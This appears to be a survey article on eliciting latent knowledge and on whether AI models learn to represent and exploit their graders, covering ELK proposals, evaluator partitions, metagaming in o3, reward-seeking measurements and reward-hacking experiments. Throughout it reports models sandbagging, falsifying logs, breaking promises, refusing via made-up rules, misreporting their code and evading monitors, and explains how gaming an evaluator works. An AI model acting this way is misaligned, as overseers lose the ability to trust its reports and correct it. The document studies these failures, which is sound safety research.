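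Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many related situations. If it reports tampering in one case but denies it in a nearly identical one where the evidence is slightly less visible, people may suspect that it is describing what people can see. A simulator would then have to keep its stories consistent across situations it has not been shown, which takes more computation. The breaker replies that the computation needed for this may depend only on how people reason, not on the size of the predictor, so with a large enough predictor, honesty would still take more computation than simulation. Christiano and colleagues say this reply is far from conclusive.

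Rewarding speed can also favour a reporter that says what people will believe instead of what is true. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, and only later work out whether the robber takes it. A reporter rewarded for answering early could learn to stop at the first step. With these questions open, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

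### Attempts to solve the problem since 2021

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new training methods. Its *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total. To win, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples already published, and ARC described new ones for the winners. One group of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that helped another AI, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. ARC replied that a reporter could use its answers as a code, passing information to the other AI through answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

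In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an *evaluation simulator* as an agent that gives the answer its evaluator believes. They prove that if the evaluator's errors in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. If the errors are random, no agent can predict them, and honesty may remain the best policy. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere.

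This last result applies to training methods that depend only on behaviour and do not favour any one of several agents that perform equally well. Real training probably does favour some, because it tends to find simple solutions first and may stop before the model has learned every quirk of its evaluator. A penalty on computation time is also meant to make training favour one of two equally successful agents. The result shows that labels cannot guarantee honesty, but it leaves open which solution training actually favours. The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers share a set of variables, so they do not cover the ontology mismatch of the fourth round.

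Experiments on language models have had mixed results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of answers that fit together according to the model. On a task that models do much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on the true answers. Human annotators reached 60%, so a model that simulated them would have been capped near that level. But the method failed when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model connected that preference with good poetry.

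The danger is that a model may represent what people believe more clearly than what is true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by adding distractions to standard datasets. In one test, they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, and most methods picked out the statements' political leaning instead. In another, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen regardless of which was right. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of honest answers to hard ones. None did reliably well, and combining the two approaches helped only in part. These particular tests used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small by current standards, so larger models may represent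 the truth more clearly.

Other researchers look for hidden knowledge inside the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the test models give hints about a secret word but never say it. When the word was "smile", a technique that reads the model's intermediate layers as if they were its output gave that word a high probability in layers 30 to 37. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares techniques like this with prompting tricks, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation. These tests are useful because the researchers know the secret and can check whether they have found it. That also makes them easier than the vault, where people do not know what to look for and the relevant fact may not correspond to a single word.

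One idea from ARC's contest was to extrapolate to better evaluators. Developers would mark each label with the quality of the evaluator who gave it, then ask the model for the answer a far better evaluator would approve. ARC objected that the model might learn how labels are actually produced at each level of quality, and could then behave badly when given a level no real process could have produced.

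*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this approach. A model had to say whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1, and accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that described how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the model was told after training that the evaluator could not be swayed, it accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement. The test was also easier than ARC's vault scenario, because rejecting a wrong sum earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1. Half of the range used in training therefore rewarded the correct answer, whereas no available evaluator in the vault scenario would reward a report of the undetectable theft.

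*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes building the distinction between the two reporters into the model's language by marking factual claims differently from statements about what a person would say. People can then ask for the factual claims. The paper acknowledges that this does not fully solve ELK, because it reaches only beliefs the model can put into words.

### Evaluators as partitions

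The vault is one case of a more general limit, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes with simple mathematics. Any evaluator sorts what it might see into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. Together these classes form a *partition*. If the evaluator's verdict depends only on what it perceives, it must give every member of a class the same verdict.

Mahran gives an example with twenty worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that reads only the final answer cannot tell the two solutions in each pair apart, and a longer rubric does not help if it still concerns only the final answer.

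The theory compares this partition with that of the system under evaluation, the *examinee*. An examinee is at least as fine as its evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. It can then pass as the evaluator's peer, because it can always ignore distinctions. If x is what the examinee perceives, its reply is

ρ(h(x))

where h converts x into the evaluator's class and ρ picks one standard reply for that class. The evaluator sees exactly what it would see from an examinee with no finer perception than its own.

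An examinee that makes coarser distinctions than its evaluator has no such option. If two inputs look the same to it, it must give both the same reply. If no single reply is acceptable for both, it fails on at least one, and an evaluator that tries both will notice.

Mahran's *echo test* makes the contrast visible. The evaluator sends a solution, and the examinee must send back one that the evaluator cannot distinguish from it. With the judge that reads only final answers, four examinees do as follows:

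| Can it tell valid from flawed reasoning? | Does it misread 8 as 3? | Result of the echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Passes on all twenty |
| No | No | Passes on all twenty |
| No | Yes | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | Fails |

The judge cannot distinguish the first two examinees, although one understands much more than the other. Passing shows the least an examinee can tell apart, but not how much more it can tell apart. If the judge treated failure as a sign that an examinee was hiding something, it would accuse the two that misread a digit and clear one that was hiding its ability to assess reasoning.

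The human simulator fits this pattern. The predictor distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one, but people watching the video do not. The simulator discards this distinction and answers as a person would, so Mahran attributes the failure to separate the two reporters to a limit of the overseer.

### What the examinee has to know and compute

The proof that a finer examinee can pass as a peer shows only that a suitable rule for replying exists. To use that rule, the examinee has to know the evaluator's classes, and the theory does not cover how it would learn them. The human simulator learns them from labels, but only for the kinds of cases that people have labelled.

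How much a wrong guess harms an AI depends on what the AI is trying to do. Mahran points out that an AI hiding an ability can imitate a weaker system poorly without being exposed, because its behaviour may match that of some other honest system. A wrong guess does more harm to an AI seeking approval. If it submits a flawed solution because it wrongly believes the judge ignores reasoning, the judge will reject the solution. Gaming therefore requires more accurate knowledge than concealment does, at least where the AI departs from honest work.

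Even partial knowledge of a monitor can make evasion several times more common, according to experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) that Mahran discusses. They asked models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it. When they knew it would read their entire output, but not what it would check, it approved 16–36%, so it still caught most of these attempts.

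The examinee must also be able to compute the matching reply, which can be much harder than telling inputs apart. Suppose an evaluator sends a very large number and accepts only its prime factors. Any system that can read digits can tell such numbers apart, so its partition is fine enough and under the theory it can pass. But it may be unable to find the factors. Conversely, a program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything. Mahran therefore limits the results to what a system can distinguish, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence.

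Gaming an evaluator requires less than the theory assumes, because the optimizer does not have to match the evaluator's perception everywhere. It may need only one set of outputs that the evaluator approves and cannot tell apart, as long as that set includes a bad output the optimizer can produce. Even an optimizer that makes coarser distinctions than its evaluator in most respects could therefore succeed.

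A coarser examinee is guaranteed to be caught only if the evaluator tests two inputs that the examinee confuses, and with a realistic number of inputs the evaluator cannot test every pair. The theory also assumes that replies are fixed and that any two inputs are either distinguishable or not. An examinee that replies at random can pass on both members of a confused pair with probability up to 1/4. Repeating the test m times lowers this limit to 4⁻ᵐ, which is less than 0.1% after five repetitions. Mahran leaves open how far the results hold when perception is a matter of degree, as it usually is in neural networks.

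### Combining evaluators that see different things

If one evaluator cannot separate two outputs, another may. Mahran proposes combining evaluators so that together they distinguish every pair of outputs that at least one of them distinguishes. In the example, a second judge could read only the reasoning. It would sort solutions into just two classes and be much cruder than the first judge, but together the two judges would separate all twenty solutions. Ten yes-or-no checks can divide outputs into as many as 1,024 classes if each check divides them differently.

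An additional evaluator helps distinguish honest from gamed outputs only if it separates some pair that the existing evaluators confuse. Asking the same judge ten times may average out random errors, but it won't separate any new pairs. Using many different AI judges may also help less than expected. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that the mistakes of frontier models become more alike as the models become more capable.

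Evaluators that together see everything relevant must still interpret it correctly. Two judges may notice that two proofs differ without knowing which is valid. A finer evaluator also does not reveal every hidden ability. If the examinee that can assess reasoning keeps returning valid solutions, it now fails whenever the original was flawed, but so does an examinee that cannot assess reasoning, so failure alone does not show that the ability is hidden. This ambiguity matters less for catching gamed outputs, because the evaluator only needs to know that the output is bad, not why the system produced it.

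The remedy depends most on whether the system can influence what the evaluators see. Suppose the vault's AI can tamper with the camera but not with a scale under the pedestal. If a robber takes the diamond while the camera shows it in place, the scale reads zero, and an evaluator that compares the two readings will notice the contradiction. If the robber leaves a stone of the same weight, both readings are consistent with a safe diamond. Mahran proves that, in general, a system that controls one source of information can use it to hide exactly those differences that no other source would reveal. This result requires that the evaluator check the sources against each other and that the system leave the other sources undisturbed.

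A log that the system cannot edit satisfies this last condition, but more text from the system does not. Christiano and colleagues also considered adding cameras that watch each other, but thought that, at best, these would happen to work for a particular system. That objection is serious if the evaluator must never be fooled, but much less serious if it only has to keep errors within limits. Adding sensors does not help at all in ARC's hardest scenario, where the AI has cut every sensor off from the world and connected it to a convincing simulation.

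## Do current models represent their graders?

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that the optimizer can predict some of its evaluator's errors. Alex and the human simulator are imaginary, but the premise also applies to real systems. Researchers can test parts of it on current models by checking whether a model represents whatever grades it and whether that representation affects what the model does. A model could meet both conditions and still be wrong about its grader, which would make the grader's mistakes hard to exploit. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, an AI safety group that tests models for developers.

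### Metagaming in the training of o3

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and researchers can read it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, searched these texts for *metagaming*, by which they mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model that has to fix a bug is metagaming if it reasons about which hidden tests will run on its code. This counts even if the model is wrong or never concludes that it is in a test.

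Researchers studied a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that went into o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. An automated monitor read the chain of thought in each sample and judged whether it contained metagaming, and the researchers averaged the share of flagged samples across test environments. They also tracked a narrower category, explicit recognition of an alignment test, as in "This looks like a test of alignment". The share of samples showing this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests over the run, although the run contained no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, while metagaming overall rose on both kinds of test. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar rise.

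In a test called Log Falsification, which pressures a model to falsify readings that exceed a required limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain why the model mentioned graders more often in that test. Training seems to have made the model more inclined to think about oversight, but it became no better at telling test transcripts from real ones when the researchers asked it afterwards.

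The inclination also depended on incentives. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, the researchers told the model that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment. Awareness of the evaluation grew over training under this rule, but not when they reversed it so that a low score would block deployment and the model had no reason to underperform.

These counts are rough. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to mean overseers outside the story, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after extensive manual review. The model also used "Redwood", apparently from the name of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, and wrote it more often than "OpenAI". Deciding what counts as outside the story also takes judgement, since the prompt in the sandbagging test openly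 mentions an evaluation.

More reasoning about graders did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. In one test, a model answers a survey in private and must then give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades. Reasoning about oversight increased over the run, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare across the training environments, and the researchers found no sign that the model had become generally malicious. However, it searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

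### Two readings of a fall in stated reasoning

The released o3 had also gone through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared it with the last checkpoint of the capabilities run:

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

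The coding test gives the model an impossible task and checks whether it falsely claims success. Safety training barely changed metagaming on that test, and metagaming more than doubled on the sandbagging test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this is because a model that already reasons about what its environment rewards can get through alignment training by revising its guess about the reward, without adopting the values the training is meant to teach.

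In Log Falsification, the model almost stopped falsifying logs and almost stopped talking about its graders, which looks like a success. It may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have learned that graders want honesty in such cases and stopped writing that thought down. Counting written statements about graders can't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce an honest log and a chain of thought that doesn't mention grading. Training against the statements would not help, since it could reward a model for leaving the reasoning out as well as for not doing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya instead want to use models' reasoning, while it is still readable, to check other detection methods.

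Stated metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are not comparable because they come from different models and count different units. The models did not show awareness of their actual deployment in any of the confirmed cases. The tests probably overstate how often metagaming occurs, because many are built around temptation and oversight, but the traffic figures leave out any metagaming the model does not write down.

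Some reasoning about graders does seem to go unwritten. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints from the o3 training run in situations where they could serve a grader by acting against someone else's interests. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. Across these tests, the checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader.

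### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and comparing how the copies behave. Their method, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, doesn't rely on what a model writes about its grader.

The researchers choose two options that work equally well, such as single and double quotation marks in Python code. They also choose a rival to the grader: the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. A language model writes thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader rewards double quotes and the leadership wants single ones. The researchers train one copy of the model they are testing to predict these documents, and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped. They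 then count how often each copy uses double quotes when writing code.

Let f be the feature (here, double quotes), G the grader and D its rival. The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of outputs with the feature. If the first copy uses double quotes 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the leadership has a negative gap. To average over several features, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, since a habit that is already nearly universal has little room to grow. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99, whereas going from 50% to 60% only raises them from 1 to 1.5.

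The method includes a rival because an earlier version without one failed. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and an honest attempt to help would then look like reward-seeking. Giving users and the grader opposite preferences rules this out.

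The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model may not believe a claim in its prompt, or may treat it as a test. When GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between grader and user in its prompt, it identified the setup as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. That choice could reflect loyalty to the user or a good guess about what the real grader was looking for. The documents also never show an AI model acting on the preferences, since a copy trained on them might just imitate that behavior.

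### What changed over training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints against every other authority. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, because then all the gaps should have grown. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a more realistic set of programming exercises, and it comes from a single training run.

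Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the procedure with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and it also widened on the Log Falsification test.

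The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A developer could find this encouraging, since a grader that rewards honesty gets honest behaviour. But the honesty depends on a belief about the grader, and might disappear if the model came to think that nobody was grading or that the grader could not detect lies.

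This is strong evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can determine what it does. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the researchers supplied the belief and did not test whether the beliefs a model forms for itself are true. Those beliefs are often false. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe cases in which a model could correctly recognize an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it would earn reward by following every instruction, including the dangerous ones. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to correct most such mistakes, but training can only correct mistakes that reduce the model's reward.

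### Validation and criticism

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, because the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, since the trained version had moved towards the user compared with the original, but it weakens the check, which relied on knowing which authority each version would favour.

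A better check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much beliefs about the grader changed the models' use of list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a different open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the cheating more deeply than Kimi K2.5. Since the documents never mentioned tampering, a narrow habit of tampering would not explain why the models trained to cheat also followed the grader's preferences about loops more closely.

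In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models against it, so they have not learned to distrust their training documents. The researchers largely conceded the point, saying that fake documents might well stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world, and that even current models could probably learn to spot them. Such a failure would be hard to recognize, because a model that recognizes the documents as fake would show no gap, just like a model that does not care about its grader.

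Another reader pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and that a model may have little reason to obey a leadership with strong views on quotation marks. The paper acknowledges that differences between the documents could favour one authority over another, but argues that they cannot explain a change between checkpoints that read the same documents. This answers the objection to the trend, but not to the size of any single gap. The same reader noted that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had received some safety training and still leaned towards the grader. It is unknown how far safety training would have reduced the gap in o3. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research problems from the same project, begins by asking whether reward-seeking models are harder to align at all.

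### System cards and outside tests of newer models

Developers now report on grader awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a section on metagaming, and the news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed such reasoning more often than GPT-5.5 did, in both evaluations and training. Yet Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, when Apollo Research tested the model, it mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. These findings can both be true, because a model can speculate about how a grader works without mentioning that it is in a test. The drop Apollo found could mean less awareness or less disclosure, and OpenAI warns in the card against taking it as simple good news.

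Forkast also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw signs that the model anticipated how overseers might monitor it and went further than GPT-5.5 in trying to avoid their checks. METR also saw the model reason a lot about the evaluation. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to settle this before a release.

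Højmark and colleagues summarize two findings from Anthropic's search for grader awareness inside its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. For Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them, and this difference grew over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

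Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives reasons not to read too much into signs that a model represents its grader. A commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes several of them. Most of the awareness looked like a passive belief that the model would be graded, though in some cases the model seemed to act to satisfy the grader. Suppressing the representation mainly removed habits of style and presentation, and produced no serious increase in misconduct. The representation was also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. The paper accepts that a model can notice its grader without working for its approval, and adds that Anthropic's snapshots came from a somewhat different version than the released model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly reports much more stated awareness of evaluations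 than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

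These scores do not measure how the awareness affected the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% could include many choices that would have been just as honest without it. But if the model behaved well mainly because it recognized the audit, the audit results would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

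*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that made a first attempt to measure the effect. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have read the line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case it was following instructions. But if the difference holds up, developers will learn less from announced tests of Fable 5.2 than from those of Fable 5.1, and audits that the model cannot recognize will become more valuable.

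Fable 5.2 also seemed almost unbelievably honest on peralice's wider set of tasks, with cheating rates near zero in most environments. An automated grader flagged some runs as cheating. peralice skimmed them and suspected bugs in the grader, but a closer look showed that the flags were correct. The model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid a material difference in what the code did.

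## Experiments that strengthen the evaluator or the optimizer

Representing its evaluator helps a model game it only if the evaluator makes errors the model can exploit. Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that some of these errors survive every improvement to the evaluator. Researchers can test this by training models against weaker and stronger evaluators and using a held-out evaluator to compare the results. They can also keep the evaluator the same and make the optimizer more capable.

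### Better judges and better deception

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges that score an answer immediately with judges that reason first, on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a *gold standard*, whose scores from 0 to 9 stood in for the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold standard graded the results on 1,000 new prompts.

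The judges that did not reason failed in the familiar way, as the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising, in most cases to the maximum, while their scores from the gold standard peaked and then fell. A larger judge generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent it.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, because the gold standard's scores kept rising, slowly at first, then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers learned why by reading 100 outputs from a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model refused requests by citing a rule it had made up, then added text praising the refusal as correct. The gold standard kept approving such outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

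The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat a baseline system 89.6% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Its score on the benchmark's "hard prompts" was lower, at 39.1%. A second model, trained with a judge that compares two answers at a time, used similar tricks and scored about 90% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts.

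Static tests of the judges had given no warning of this. Before training any models on the judges' scores, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold standard on 738 fixed examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold standard's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
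| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard equally well but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. The test examples were ordinary answers, which all five judges scored much like the gold standard did. Training pushed the models towards unusual answers that the test did not cover. The outcome depended on which of a judge's errors the models could reach, while the test measured only the average error.

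All five judges ended up giving high scores to bad answers, but they differed in whether the gold standard made the same mistakes. A judge that had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning probably learned its errors too, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. Any held-out evaluator can have this problem, because keeping it out of training doesn't prevent it from sharing the training judge's errors. In this case a different kind of evaluator caught the failure easily, since anyone reading the output can see that it contains no essay.

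The models found the trick through training alone, without being told what their judge was looking for. The experiment therefore supports premises 3 and 5, that some errors are within reach and that some survive an improvement, but it is not evidence that the optimizer can predict these errors. A model that predicted its judge might have found the trick long before step 700, or found one that human readers would also miss.

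### What blind training can find

Blind training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore predicts which of a judge's loopholes a model will learn to exploit from how often it already gives answers that the judge wrongly rewards. In one test, a model exploited a deliberately flawed judge, with about 300 such answers over 300 training steps. For another judge, the researchers expected fewer than 0.17 such answers per step, or about 50 in total, and decided training against it was not worthwhile.

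The starting point also matters in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). Let p be the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts, and q the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. The share that are both accepted and correct is then

p(1 − q)

When q started at 0.5, acceptance rose during training while correctness fell. For example, if p rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and q from 0.5 to 0.7, correctness would fall from 0.20 to 0.18. When q started at 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose for as long as the researchers recorded them.

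Wahi's observation that some errors are harmless also held up in an experiment. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against several deliberately degraded evaluators, while an exact evaluator scored every output for comparison. Evaluators that still ranked outputs correctly, including an AI judge, were harmless.

These findings are less reassuring when the optimizer models its evaluator, because it does not have to find exploits by chance.

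### Judge quality and the capability gap

According to the pessimistic argument, problems grow as the optimizer becomes more capable than its evaluator. If this *capability gap* is what matters, even a good judge may fail against a much better model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve school maths problems, with rewards from a judge that saw the model's solution but not the correct answer.

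Within one model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. As the smaller model trained, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 45% to 99% with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, from 27% to 86% with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Accuracy on new problems hardly improved under any judge. In a typical false acceptance, every step of the solution was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Size was not the only factor, because two judges of similar size from other families ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

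One planned comparison contradicted the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how soon the judge is fooled. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet it was fooled 3.5 times sooner in training. But 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it could solve about as many of the problems as that model. The results therefore provide little evidence about an optimizer far more capable than its evaluator, the case that worries pessimists most.

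*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and open-ended questions about medicine and science. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, and a panel of three frontier models checked the judge. The researchers took the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its judge, and measured the share on which all three panel members disagreed with the judge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

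Using a larger optimizer did not worsen the result in the medical experiment. When the researchers repeated it with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. However, size is only one way to strengthen an optimizer, and none of these models had any information about its judge.

The strong judge in this study was the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold standard, and in their study a made-up rule deceived it. Checking criteria one by one may have protected it here, since a refusal would satisfy few of them. But the rubric had blind spots. Judges who applied it preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate and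 less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues had improved how the judge applied the criteria, and the remaining errors came from the criteria themselves, much as we would expect from premise 5.

### Earlier studies with people and simulated users

An earlier experiment seemed to show the same problem with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers under time pressure, before and after the model was trained. In one setup with questions about a long story, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. For programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model's accuracy barely changed.

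In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the original study's setup. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the stories at all. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to be persuasive. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories, the gaming disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. Still, the result bears on premise 4 because it suggests that training can favour honest work once the model can do it and the evaluator can recognize it.

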